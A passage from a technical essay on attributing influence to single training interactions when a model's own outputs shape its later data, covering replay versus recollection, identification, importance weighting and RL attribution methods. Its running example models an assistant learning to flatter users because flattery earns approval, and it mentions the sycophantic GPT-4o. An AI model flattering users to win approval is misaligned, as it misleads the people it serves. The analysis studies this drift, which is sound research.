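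The accuracy depends on whether we measure the gap in absolute terms or relative to replay influence. Replay influence also shrinks with the step, so the *relative* gap falls only in proportion to the step. In the two-user example, the correction falls from 24% of replay influence to 2.4%.

A smaller step also tends to come with more rounds of learning, which offsets the benefit. At a step of 0.02, Ana's recollection influence is twice her replay influence after 29 rounds. At 0.01, the growth factor is 1.012 and the ratio reaches two after 58 rounds. A company that halves the step and runs the loop for twice as long therefore doesn't improve relative accuracy.

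The dependence on the number of rounds also appears in Rege's proof. For a constant step size and n later rounds, his limit is

gap ≤ L · n² · η² / (16c³)

where L limits how fast f changes with p, and c is the policy margin, meaning that p always stays between c and 1 − c. Take L = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.001. The limit is 0.00625 for 10 rounds and 62.5 for 1,000 rounds. Since p stays between 0.1 and 0.9, removing an interaction could never change the final p by more than 0.8, so a limit of 62.5 rules out nothing. Even the limit for 10 rounds is not very informative, because under the same conditions the replay influence itself cannot exceed 0.0025. The limit on the gap is below that ceiling only for six rounds or fewer.

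This is a weakness of the bound, not evidence that the gap is large. The proof assumes the worst case, in which p moves by the maximum amount in the same direction every round. It also assumes that an early change never shrinks, but in Rege's bandit every rewarded pull on a fixed log shrinks an earlier difference in the log-odds. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether replay is a good approximation for long runs with small steps.

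Replay can also be inaccurate when an influence fades. With the pull of 0.03 in Ana's example, each round of replay on a fixed log multiplies her effect by 0.97, because the pull shrinks the difference and nothing counteracts it. When the assistant collects its own data, the factor is 0.994, because flattery continues to earn approval. After 115 rounds, her influence has faded to about 0.0006 under replay and to about 0.01, roughly 17 times as much, when the assistant collects its own data.

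### Evidence from feedback loops

Most experiments on feedback loops track a model's overall bias or variety over many rounds, not the effect of a single example. They still help identify which conditions make a loop enlarge differences.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022), an early study of this question, examined models whose outputs enter the historical record from which developers later collect new training data. It tracked measures of bias, such as gender bias in a model's predictions, in image classification, in labeling people's roles in pictures, and in text generation. Bias stayed nearly stable in some loops and grew in others, depending largely on whether the model's outputs resembled random samples from its training data. For example, if 60% of the answers in the data are flattering, a model that reproduces this proportion keeps the next data set at about 60%, while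 a model that always gives the most common kind of answer makes the next data set 100% flattering.

The evidence on people and chatbots suggests amplification but is less direct. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in as a feedback loop entrenching confident false beliefs across a population. In its simulations, such a loop visibly reduced the diversity of people's knowledge and values well before lock-in was complete. The paper also found that the diversity of concepts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, fell around the release of new model versions. It describes this as partial support for the hypothesis, which seems right. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides what it learned from users, so the timing alone cannot show that feedback caused the decline.

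In a more controlled experiment, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found both amplification and stability in the same system. The experiment trained an image generator in a loop with simulated users. In each of 20 rounds, the generator produced 10,000 images of ten kinds of object, the users selected 5,000 they liked, and the generator trained on the selection. The users' preferences also shifted towards what the generator produced. When the users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95%, but cats became dominant if the users initially preferred cats.

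Adding real images changed the outcome. When they made up 90% of the training data in each round, all ten kinds stayed close to equal shares, whichever kind the users had preferred at the start. When users initially preferred airplanes and half the data was real, the initial preference still had a visible effect: frogs, horses, ships and trucks each ended at about 6% to 8%.

This is good evidence that outside data can stabilize a loop, but weaker evidence that a small early difference grows by itself. The simulated preferences drifted by only 1% per round, so after 20 rounds about 82% of the weight was still on the original preference. The users pushed towards airplanes in every round, whereas Ana interacts with the model only once.

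Wei and colleagues' theorems don't settle the matter either, because neither covers these runs. The first guarantees that one kind of image takes over only if that kind already makes up more than three quarters of the output, and airplanes began at 10%. The second guarantees a single stable outcome when the share of user-selected images is very small. With the experiment's settings, their formula puts the maximum share at about one in ten billion, while the stable runs used 10%. As with Rege's bound, the loop was stable under much broader conditions than the proof guarantees.

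*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) uses data on German job seekers to illustrate limits on a model's error when people react to its predictions. It does not show whether the effect of a single interaction fades or grows.

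## When can logged data reveal what would have been collected instead?

We could calculate Ana's recollection influence because we had chosen the probabilities that Ben approves of flattering and blunt answers. A company has only a log of what people did with the assistant it deployed. That is enough for replay, but recollection also depends on what people would have done with a different assistant, and the log may not be enough to determine that.

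Statisticians call a quantity identified if the probabilities of the observable data, together with the assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. More of the same data makes the estimate of an identified quantity more precise, but it does not make an unidentified quantity identified. For example, a shop that has always charged the same price can estimate its average daily sales precisely from its records, but those records do not determine how much it would sell at twice the price.

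### Identical logs, different influences

Rege proves that recollection influence is not identified in general. His proof uses a learner with two rounds, whose state is a single number θ. The first interaction is the same in every run. After it, θ equals the interaction's learning weight minus 1, so θ is 0 after a normal update and −1 if the learner skips the update. The second interaction is either a 1 or a 0, and the probability of a 1 is

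σ(gθ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gθ))

where g is a fixed number that describes how strongly the environment reacts to the learner's state. The learner then sets θ to the result of the second interaction, and f is this final θ.

In the real runs, θ is 0 when the second round begins. The probability of a 1 is then one half whatever g is, so a million logs from an environment with g = 2 would look just like a million from one with g = −2. Replay does not help distinguish the two environments. The altered learner ends at the recorded value of the second interaction, whether 0 or 1, so the replay influence is zero on every possible log. But if the altered learner collects its own second interaction, the probability of a 1 depends on g, and the recollection influence is g/4.

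| g | Probability of a 1 in the real logs | Replay influence | Recollection influence | Average f if the learner skips the first update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.12 |

Rege's theorem holds even if we know the real probability of every continuation and the final f each would produce at every learning weight. This knowledge does not include how the probabilities of later interactions change when the learner's state changes. In Rege's example, the real learner always enters the second round at θ = 0, so logs contain no data on how the environment behaves at any other value.

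If g were part of the company's own code, the company could look it up. Rege therefore uses the same construction to prove another result, in which the company knows its update rule and output probabilities, and the second interaction is a user's question or reaction. In this result, g describes people, and the recollection influence is still g/4.

A longer log covers more states because p changes as the assistant learns. But the update rule determines p from the earlier interactions, so each history in the log has only one value of p. If later users behave differently, the log alone does not show whether they are reacting to the new p or to the interactions that produced it. To separate the two, the company has to assume something about its users.

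### Reweighting the logged futures

One useful assumption is action-only dependence, the condition that the model affects later data only through its outputs, whose probabilities are known. Each round then consists of a user's question x, the model's answer a and the user's reaction r, with probability

D(x | log so far) · π(a | x, θ) · P(r | x, a, log so far)

Here D gives the probabilities of questions, π those of answers and P those of reactions. Only π depends on the model's parameters θ. When we divide the probability of a given future under the altered model by its probability under the real one, D and P cancel, and we are left with a weight:

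W = product over later rounds of π(a | x, θ altered) / π(a | x, θ real)

We find the recollection average by training the altered model on each real future, multiplying its final f by W, and averaging the results. This is replay plus a correction for how likely each future would have been.

For Ben, the weight is 0.5/0.7 if he gets a flattering answer and 0.5/0.3 if he gets a blunt one:

| Ben's interaction | Share of real futures | Weight | Reweighted share | Final p without Ana's update |
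|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering, thumbs-up | 0.56 | 0.714 | 0.40 | 0.7 |
| Flattering, no thumbs-up | 0.14 | 0.714 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Blunt, thumbs-up | 0.12 | 1.667 | 0.20 | 0.3 |
| Blunt, no thumbs-up | 0.18 | 1.667 | 0.30 | 0.5 |

The reweighted average is again 0.54, but this time we did not use Ben's approval probabilities. The company needs only the shares of real futures, which it can observe, and its own assistant's probabilities of choosing each answer.

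The method also requires overlap, which means the real model must have had some chance of doing anything the altered model might do. Suppose Ana's thumbs-up raised p from 0.8 to 1. The real assistant now flatters everyone, but without her update it would have had a 20% chance of giving Ben a blunt answer, and the logs don't show how he would have reacted to one. The average final p without her update could therefore be anything from 0.888, if he always approves of bluntness, to 0.928, if he never does.

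Overlap also fails if a product always gives the answer it rates highest, or shows a suggestion only when a score passes a cut-off. Even a small update can then make the product choose something that never appears in the logs. Choosing randomly among answers avoids this problem if the company can recover the probabilities it used.

Rege has two remaining conditions. The company must know the update rule, so that it can work out what the altered model would have been in each round, and it must be able to calculate f from the final model and the probabilities of the real data. When f is p, the company can read f directly from the model. If f were the share of users who approve of the final assistant's answers, the company would also need the approval rates, which it could estimate from logs containing both kinds of answer. If f were approval among next year's users, the logs would not determine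 it, because those users' tastes may differ.

Rege states the result for small changes in the learning weight. The same argument covers complete removal, as in Ana's case, if overlap holds for the model without the update.

### What users may react to

Action-only dependence still allows D and P to depend on the whole log, so users may react to any earlier question, answer or reaction, including other people's. A regular user may tire of compliments after the tenth one, and Ben may trust the assistant because of what Ana told him about her conversation. Neither causes a bias, because the logs that contain many compliments also record how people behave after receiving them.

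The condition fails when the model's state reaches users by a route outside the log. Suppose the company publishes a flattery score for every version of the assistant, and Ben reads it before he starts. With the real assistant, at p = 0.7, he approves of flattery with probability 0.8. Without Ana's update, the score would have been based on p = 0.5. If that score would have lowered Ben's approval probability to 0.6, the true average without the update is 0.52. If it would have raised the probability to 1, the true average is 0.56. Reweighting gives 0.54 in both cases, because the logs show only how Ben reacts to the score for 0.7.

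Whether press coverage is harmless depends on how the reporter learned about the model. If she chatted with the ordinary product and the company logged the chats, her article is a reaction to logged outputs. If she relied on the company's internal tests, or tried the same model in another firm's product, the model has influenced her readers in a way the log doesn't record. The same distinction applies to word of mouth. For example, a log that keeps only rated answers omits every unrated answer that someone showed to a friend.

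If the log shows that a user got a blunt answer and never came back, the company can treat leaving as another kind of reaction. But if it deletes conversations without a rating, it cannot tell which answers drove people away. Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients drop out of a study. Díaz, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Non-parametric causal effects based on longitudinal modified treatment policies*, require that researchers have some chance of still observing a patient at the next step, whatever her recorded history. They also require the record to include the factors that affect both her treatment and her later condition. An assistant's log could fail this second requirement if the product adjusts its answers to a user's mood but does not record the mood.

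Most of these routes apply to a general-purpose chatbot. People read about new versions, as they could in OpenAI's notices about the sycophantic GPT-4o, and they may use the same model in several products. A feature such as Cursor Tab comes closer to action-only dependence, because programmers mainly experience the model through its suggestions in one editor.

A single interaction probably changes very little of what newspapers or friends say about an assistant. But its effect through the logged answers may also be very small, so to justify ignoring the unlogged effect, the company would have to argue that it is small compared with the logged one.

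### One deployment gives one future

Even if all the conditions hold, the formula averages over many possible futures, and a deployment produces only one. In the real log, Ben got a flattering answer and gave it a thumbs-up, so the weighted value is 0.714 × 0.7 = 0.5. Without the thumbs-up, it would have been 0.36, and for a blunt answer without a thumbs-up, 0.83. The values average to 0.54 over many repetitions, but no single value is a reliable estimate.

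A longer log does not always reveal what else could have been collected. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, give an example with two options, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. A coin toss in the first round decides which option the algorithm chooses from then on. Its expected reward per round is 0.5, but the average in any single run is either 0 or 1, however long the run lasts. Similarly, if an assistant drifts towards constant flattery or constant bluntness, a single deployment does not show how likely that outcome was.

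Suppose the company did have many logs, perhaps from separate groups of users who each had their own copy of the assistant. The weights would still cause trouble over long periods, because they multiply from round to round. The spread of the weights depends on their second moment, the average of W². If the real assistant flatters with probability 0.7 in every round and the altered one with probability 0.5, the second moment for one round is

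0.7 × (0.5/0.7)² + 0.3 × (0.5/0.3)² ≈ 1.19

After 10 rounds it is 1.19¹⁰, or about 5.7, and after 50 rounds it is about 6,000. As a rule of thumb, the company would then need about 6,000 logs from the real assistant to get as much information as one log from the altered assistant would give.

The two assistants typically produce different logs. Over 50 rounds, the real assistant gives about 15 blunt answers, while the altered one would give about 25. A log with 15 blunt answers has a weight of only 0.016. A log with 25 has a weight of 78, but only about one real log in 400 contains that many. A few rare logs therefore dominate the average, and if the company has none of them, its estimate will usually be far too low.

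Smaller changes are easier to handle. If the probabilities were 0.52 and 0.50 in every round, the second moment would be 1.08 after 50 rounds and about 5 after 1,000. However, the influence the company wants to detect would usually be smaller too. Long answers make the problem harder because a language model chooses every token with some probability, so the weight for one answer is itself a product over hundreds of tokens.

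Thomas and Brunskill (2016) describe the same trade-off in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. Standard importance weighting gives the right answer on average, but its estimates typically vary a lot when the period being evaluated is long. Their estimator combines the weights with a model of the environment, and in their experiments its mean squared error was often orders of magnitude lower than existing methods'. It is designed to compare fixed policies, but an assistant that keeps learning changes its policy as it goes.

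### Testing learning algorithms on random logs

Engineers sometimes want to know how a new learning algorithm would perform before they deploy it to users. Because the algorithm would collect its own data, they have to work out what data it would have collected. Li and colleagues developed a method for this at Yahoo, which had to choose news articles for its front page.

The method starts from a log of visits in which the site chose each article at random. For each visit in turn, it checks which article the new algorithm would have shown. If the visitor saw that article, the algorithm learns from the visitor's reaction. Otherwise, the method discards the visit and leaves the algorithm unchanged. Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm is as likely to receive any given sequence of data this way as it would be if it had run live.

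We could also use this method for attribution. Suppose the company has a log in which the assistant chose between flattery and bluntness by tossing a fair coin. The company runs the learning rule through parts of this log many times, starting half of the runs at p = 0.7 and half at p = 0.5. Each run goes through about two logged users to find one who can stand in for Ben. The averages for the two halves approach 0.788 and 0.54, so their difference approaches 0.248, which is Ana's recollection influence.

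The method needs about KT logged visits to simulate T rounds with K options, so 50 rounds of Ana's assistant would take about 100 users. It needs far less data than reweighting because Li and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that visitors are independent draws from a fixed population, so any visitor can fill the next place. Action-only dependence allows later users to react to what happened to earlier ones. If they do, the company cannot skip a user, because the next user was reacting to a history that differs from the simulated one. It would need a logged sequence that matches all 50 of the simulated assistant's choices, and the chance of a match is one in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

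Yahoo's site did not fully satisfy the assumption. Visitors who saw an article repeatedly were presumably less likely to click on it, so Li and colleagues counted consecutive views of the same article as one. Unlogged business rules also sometimes forced the site to show a particular article, which changed the live click rates. Li and colleagues calculated the ratio between simulated and live click rates for three learning systems. The ratio varied from day to day but was similar across systems on any given day. They then plotted one system's ratios against another's for two pairs of systems. The slopes were 1.02 and 1.11, where a slope of 1 would mean that the rules affected both systems equally.

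This is good evidence that random logs can show which of several systems will do better. It is weaker evidence that they can measure the effect of a single interaction, because an 11% discrepancy could easily exceed the effect of one thumbs-up. Two nearly identical versions of the same assistant would probably share most of that discrepancy, but Li and colleagues did not test systems that similar.

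The method also discards most of the data. Yahoo logged about 40 million events over ten days, with about 20 articles to choose from at any moment, so a simulation could use only about 2 million of the events. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) points out that discarding events also speeds up time for the simulated algorithm. If an article stays on the site for two days and the method keeps one visit in 20, the algorithm gets only as many visits as the site receives in 2.4 hours. Logging for longer does not help, because the later visits concern different articles.

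*Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2016) extended the approach to systems that make several decisions in a row. One of its methods accepts or rejects the system's whole series of decisions for one person, called an episode, depending on how likely the tested algorithm would have been to make the same ones. The method allows people to react to anything that happened earlier in their own episode, but it assumes that they do not react to other people's episodes, so it would not work if Ana's conversation changed how Ben behaves.

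One test of these methods used data from 11,550 players of Treefrog Treasure, a game that teaches fractions. With four decisions per player and a tested algorithm that made fairly random choices, accepting whole episodes produced about 261 simulated episodes on average before the data ran out, compared with about 174 for a method that reused single decisions. Accepting whole episodes gets harder as they get longer, and the method did much worse than the alternatives in a test problem with 20 steps.

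Running out of data can also bias the results. If a log contains few blunt answers, simulations in which the assistant becomes blunt tend to stop early. The longest simulations are mostly those in which it kept flattering people, so averaging over them would overestimate p. Mandel and colleagues can remove this bias for whole episodes by fixing the acceptance rate in advance, but that version of their method usually accepted hardly any episodes.

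### Tools from medical statistics

Rege takes much of his formal framework from research on medical treatments that change over time. Doctors adjust a treatment to the patient's condition, and the treatment affects her later condition, much as an assistant's answers affect what users do next. To predict the effect of a different treatment policy, statisticians can use g-computation, a method James Robins introduced. They estimate how patients respond at each step, replace the real treatment probabilities with those of the new policy, and calculate the outcomes from the first step onward.

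The company could do the same with one long log. If users' tastes never change, it can use later users' responses to estimate approval rates of 0.8 for flattery and 0.4 for bluntness, then recalculate Ben's four outcomes with the assistant at p = 0.5. It doesn't need many separate futures because it treats every user in the log as evidence about Ben. But if users also react to what happened to earlier users, the company has to model those reactions correctly.

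Errors in such a model can build up. In a small test problem, Mandel and colleagues fitted a model to 100 logged steps and used it to predict how a learning algorithm would perform. The predictions were fairly accurate at first but soon became very poor, greatly overstating how fast the algorithm learned. The method that accepts or rejects logged data was more accurate and stopped when it ran out of data.

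Díaz and colleagues study modified treatment policies, which shift the treatment that patients would otherwise have received instead of assigning everyone the same one. In their main example, they ask how survival in intensive care would change if patients with respiratory failure had better blood oxygen levels by a fixed amount. For yes-or-no treatments, they include a version proposed by Kennedy that multiplies the odds of treatment by a constant δ:

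new probability = δq / (δq + 1 − q)

where q is the original probability. Skipping Ana's update fits this pattern. It changes the odds that Ben gets flattery from 7 to 3 to even, so δ is 3/7. A shift of this kind always satisfies overlap, because it leaves a probability of zero at zero and a probability of one at one.

Díaz and colleagues also develop doubly robust estimators, which combine a model of how patients respond with a model of how doctors choose treatments. One of them approaches the correct answer as the data grow if, at every time point, at least one of the two models is right. *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023), a tutorial, recommends such estimators because researchers can fit both models with machine learning and still measure the uncertainty correctly. These estimators would suit a company that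 knows exactly how its assistant chooses answers, because a mistaken model of its users would not by itself bias the result in large samples.

However, these guarantees require many independent histories, such as one per patient in a medical study. Ana, Ben and everyone after them use the same assistant, which carries the effects of each interaction to the next user, so without further assumptions the whole deployment provides only one history.

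## How much does ignoring the changed data matter in the experiments run so far?

A company with one long log of real users can seldom calculate recollection influence. It is easier for researchers who train software agents in simulators, because they can remove some data, let the altered agent act again, and see what happens. Since 2025 they have developed several methods for scoring training data in such loops, but most ignore how removing data changes what the agent collects later. This is reasonable only if those changes matter little.

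The agents usually learn with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which works in rounds. In each round, the current agent acts in its environment and records what happens in logs called rollouts. PPO uses these rollouts to make many small updates to the agent, and the updated agent collects new rollouts for the next round. Each recorded action has an estimated advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the agent's usual behavior in that situation. The updates make actions with a positive advantage more likely.

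### Scores within one round

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts TracIn to score how each record in a round affects a property f, which can be the probability of a certain action or a substitute for the agent's average reward. For each update that uses a record, the method multiplies the gradient that describes how the record pushes the agent's parameters by the gradient that describes which push would raise f. The score is positive if the two mostly agree.

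Hu and colleagues followed a record's effect only to the end of its round. After that, the altered agent would collect different data, and they saw no direct way to calculate that difference with gradients because the sampling is random. They warned that ignoring the changed data could cause errors that compound exponentially over many rounds.

Within a single round, replay and recollection are the same, because the agent has already collected all the data. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem of later data by leaving later rounds out of their scores. Even within the round, the scores only approximate replay, because they don't account for how one update changes the effect of the next. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation.

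The scores are still useful. In a simple grid game, the records with the worst scores tended to have badly wrong advantage estimates, such as a positive advantage for a poor move. When Hu and colleagues removed low-scoring records before each round's updates, agents on six simulated tasks needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary training.

### Replay over several rounds

*Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 workshop paper from an overlapping group, follows a record's effect into later rounds. It defines influence by removing the record and retraining the agent on the later rollouts that the original agent collected. This is the replay counterfactual, which the paper calls replay leave-one-out. The paper's estimates correlate strongly with retraining results.

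In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test over one to five rounds, again with the rollouts fixed. Their estimates correlated highly with the effects of retraining, and the correlation fell only slowly as they added rounds. TracIn did well over one round but missed the longer-term effects. Together, these tests are good evidence that researchers can approximate replay without retraining for every record. They don't measure how well replay approximates recollection, because the retrained agents never collected their own data.

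### Adding the effect on later data

Liu and colleagues' main definition of influence allows the later data to change. They remove one sample from one update, continue training, and let the altered agent collect its own rollouts from the next round on. This is recollection applied to a single occurrence of the sample, and it has the same sign as ordinary leave-one-out.

RL-IF estimates this influence without retraining. It follows Δ, the difference between the altered agent's parameters and the real agent's. At first, Δ is the change that comes from leaving out the sample's contribution to its own update. In a later round t, update j changes the difference as follows:

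Δ(t, j) = A · Δ(t, j − 1) + B · Δ(t, 0)

with A = I − (η/b) · H and B = −(η/b) · Σ ∇ℓ(x) · ∇ln P(x)ᵀ

Here η is the step size, b is the number of samples in the update, and ℓ(x) is the loss on sample x. I is the identity matrix, which leaves Δ unchanged, and H is the sum of the samples' Hessians. P(x) is the probability that the agent collects sample x. A and B change with every update.

The first term, A · Δ(t, j − 1), is the optimization term. It is how much of the difference just before the update would remain if both agents trained on the same samples. Where the loss curves upwards, a small step moves both agents towards the same low point, so the difference shrinks.

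The sampling term, B · Δ(t, 0), adds the effect of collecting different samples. It uses the difference at the start of the round because the agent collects all of the round's data then. For each sample, ∇ln P(x) shows whether the altered agent would have been more or less likely to collect it, and −(η/b) · ∇ℓ(x) is the update that the sample causes. The sampling term multiplies the two and sums the products over all samples. It plays the same role as the future-law correction.

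In Ana's example, skipping her update creates a difference of −0.2. All steps have a fixed size, so training both versions on the same later interaction leaves the difference unchanged, and A is 1. If p rises by 0.1, the average step that Ben causes rises by 0.024, of which 0.016 comes from more approved flattery and 0.008 from less approved bluntness. B is therefore 0.24, and after Ben the difference is

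1 × (−0.2) + 0.24 × (−0.2) = −0.248

This is the recollection influence with the leave-one-out sign. Without the sampling term, the result is −0.2, as under replay.

In practice, RL-IF has to estimate B from the samples the real agent collected. With only Ben's recorded interaction, the estimate of B would be 0.2/0.7, or 0.286, and the estimate of Ana's influence would be −0.257. Other interactions would give different estimates, but on average the estimates are right. A round of PPO usually contains thousands of samples, so much of this error averages out.

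Liu and colleagues also simplify P(x), the probability of a sample. This probability depends on how likely the agent is to reach a situation and how likely it is to choose a certain action there, but RL-IF uses only the probability of the action. For a walking robot, this leaves out how a different first step changes its posture for the second. In a long conversation with an assistant, it would leave out how a different answer changes the user's next question. Even the version of RL-IF with the sampling term therefore captures only part of the sampling effect.

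### Does the sampling term make the scores more accurate?

The randomness of training usually hides the effect of removing one sample, so Liu and colleagues used the linear datamodeling score, which tests attribution methods on groups of samples. They chose many random subsets of the data and predicted the effect of removing each one by adding up a method's scores for the samples in it. They then retrained without each subset to measure the actual effect. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects. It is 1 if the method ranks the subsets perfectly and about 0 if its predictions are unrelated to the results.

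The test used two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah, and covered two consecutive rounds of training. Liu and colleagues chose 100 subsets of 4,096 samples each. For each subset, they retrained the agent 32 times without those samples, letting the altered agent collect new rollouts, and averaged the results.

| Method | Score on Ant | Score on HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
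| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF without the sampling term | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF with the sampling term | 0.192 | 0.218 |

RL-IF clearly beat TracIn, so following a sample's effect through later updates helps. But Liu and colleagues concluded that the sampling effect adds little to the optimization effect in these tasks.

They got a different result on FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses an icy grid without falling into a hole. They tested the removal of single samples, again over two rounds and with new rollouts, using 256 retraining runs. The correlation between RL-IF's predictions and the actual effects was 0.687 with the sampling term and 0.461 without it. TracIn, the simpler method, scored 0.538, so it did better on average than RL-IF without the sampling term. The 0.461 and 0.538 figures have standard errors of about 0.16, so the size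 of the improvement is uncertain. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the sampling effect is small everywhere.

Liu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the agents' training. The learning rate on FrozenLake was 50 times the rate on the two robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. With a larger learning rate, a single sample changes the agent's behavior more, and the changed data then have a larger effect on the next update. The largest curvature of the loss was also lower on FrozenLake, at 1.3 compared with 65 for HalfCheetah and 2,400 for Ant. With less curvature, training does less to shrink the difference the sample made. The action probabilities were less sensitive to the parameters on FrozenLake, so sensitivity does not explain the result. The role of the learning rate fits Rege's theorem that the gap between averaged replay and recollection is small when steps are small. Three environments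 are too few to show which of these factors matters most.

### Why the sampling effect may still be large

The results for Ant and HalfCheetah do not show that the sampling effect itself is negligible there, because a correlation ignores the overall size of the predictions. Consider three versions of Ana's interaction:

| Ana's interaction | Replay influence | Recollection influence |
|---|---|---|
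| Flattering, thumbs-up | 0.2 | 0.248 |
| No thumbs-up | 0 | 0 |
| Blunt, thumbs-up | −0.2 | −0.248 |

Replay puts the three in the right order and correlates perfectly with recollection, but it understates both nonzero influences by about a fifth. A test based on correlations would therefore give the two methods the same score. Such a test is good enough for finding the most harmful samples, but not for measuring how much a sample changed the model.

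The scores for the two robots are also low, at a correlation of about 0.2, which leaves most of the variation between subsets unexplained. Some of that variation is probably noise, even after 32 retraining runs per subset. Some may come from sampling effects that both versions of RL-IF miss, such as changes in a robot's posture. Retraining each altered agent separately on the stored rollouts and on new ones, then measuring the difference, would be more informative.

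The test also gave the altered agent little time to act differently, because with two rounds it could collect only one new set of rollouts before training ended. In Ana's example with a step of 0.02, the future-law correction would be only 2.4% of replay influence in a two-round test, although it grows to 100% after 29 later users.

Liu and colleagues do have a theorem about longer runs. It limits the gap between the calculations with and without the sampling term after H later rounds to at most

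e^α · H^α − 1

times an upper limit on how much the optimization effect can magnify a difference. The constant α is larger when the steps are larger, the gradients are larger, or the data respond more strongly to the agent. If α is 0.1, the formula gives 18% after two rounds and 63% after 50, which suggests slow growth.

This slow growth depends on the step size falling over time. The theorem assumes that the step in the second later round is half as large as in the first, and that the step in the 50th is one fiftieth as large. If every round could contribute as much as the first, the same argument would give 1.1⁵⁰ − 1, or about 116, instead of 0.63. Both figures are upper limits, so the real gap could be much smaller. But an assistant that has to keep learning from new users cannot shrink its steps indefinitely, so the theorem gives little reason to expect a small gap for such a system.

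The theorem does not cover the Ant experiment either, going by the training settings that Liu and colleagues list. It requires the product of the learning rate, the curvature and the number of updates per round to be less than 1. For Ant, the learning rate is 0.0001, the curvature is about 2,400, and the agent goes through each round's data 20 times, which takes at least 20 updates, so the product is at least about 4.8. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, while the Ant agent trained with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step separately for every parameter. The nearly equal scores on Ant are therefore an experimental finding without support from the theorem.

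These simulators are also limited because nothing in them adapts to the agent. A robot that walks differently will visit different positions, but the simulated ground always responds to a given movement in the same way. Real users may change how they respond, and experiments with simulated robots cannot show how much that would matter.

Liu and colleagues say that the sampling term is often smaller than the optimization term in the settings they studied, but that "this need not hold universally", and they leave open when it would dominate. Their evidence suggests that the sampling term does not help to rank data on tasks like Ant and HalfCheetah over a round or two. It is much weaker evidence about a product that learns from its users for months.

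### Filtering out harmful data

Whether a sample appears to help or harm can depend on the number of rounds. Liu and colleagues describe two samples from LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft, that looked harmful over a short horizon but helped over a longer one. This can happen when a sample teaches the agent to steady the craft. More rounds of replay might be enough to reveal the benefit of a LunarLander sample, unlike in the reversal Rege proved, where replay and recollection disagree over the same number of rounds. Short-term scores also tended to overvalue samples from late in an episode.

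Liu and colleagues built a filtering method called RINSE to make use of longer-term effects. It trains an agent normally for up to five rounds and scores all the samples. It then restores the agent from the start of those rounds and retrains it on the stored rollouts, leaving out some of the worst samples. The scores omit the sampling term to save computation. On six simulated tasks, RINSE needed on average 42.8% fewer rollouts than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance.

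This is good evidence that the scores help select data, but it does not show that they match recollection influence. The filter of Hu and colleagues, whose scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, also reduced the number of rollouts on the same six tasks by about 32% on average. On FrozenLake, where leaving out the sampling term seemed to make the scores less accurate, RINSE still needed only about half as many rollouts as ordinary PPO. A filter can work well as long as most of the samples it removes are harmful, even if its scores don't accurately measure how harmful they are.

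Liu and colleagues also tested RINSE on a language model, GPT-Neo 2.7B, which they trained to write less toxic text. The model continued a set of prompts and was rewarded for continuations that a hate-speech classifier rated harmless. A different classifier measured toxicity on new prompts. RINSE reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as Hu and colleagues' filter. At the same level of toxicity, its text was at least as fluent and varied as text from standard training.

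The comparison between the two filters may be unfavorable to the older one. Liu and colleagues used a discard ratio of 10% for both. In their own toxicity experiment, Hu and colleagues had removed every record with a negative score, about half of the data, and reported that this cut the total running time to about a quarter.

We can't learn much about users' reactions from the toxicity test. The prompts came from a fixed collection and the reward from a fixed classifier, so a change in the model could affect only its own continuations. RINSE also scored the data over only two rounds at a time. If people had written the prompts and rated the replies, a less toxic model might have received different prompts and ratings.

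### Methods for training language models to reason

Other researchers use similar scores in post-training, when developers refine a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. They mainly want to save computation or improve the model's reasoning, so an exact counterfactual matters less to them.

Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, score a model's attempts at solving problems. An attempt gets a positive score if learning from it would push the parameters in roughly the same direction as learning from solutions that people prefer. Their method, I-PPO, discards attempts with negative scores and gives higher-scoring ones more weight. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, I-PPO raised exact-match accuracy by about 6 to 13 percentage points over ordinary PPO in five models. Like the scores of Hu and colleagues, these scores estimate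 the effect of the current update and don't account for the attempts that the model will make in later rounds.

In *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) score the problems themselves. Exact scores would require the current model to write new solutions, and in one of their settings, writing solutions took about nine times as long as the training step that followed. Their method, CROPI, instead reuses solutions the model wrote before training began, reweighting each by how likely the current model would be to write it compared with the original model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, CROPI trained on only the best 10% of problems at each stage and sped up training by a factor of 2.66, measured in steps.

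CROPI's weights resemble those that turn replay into recollection, but they correct for how the model has already changed since it wrote the stored solutions. To estimate recollection influence, they would have to compare the current model's future with that of a model that had not trained on the problem. CROPI estimates only how useful a problem is for the model as it is now.

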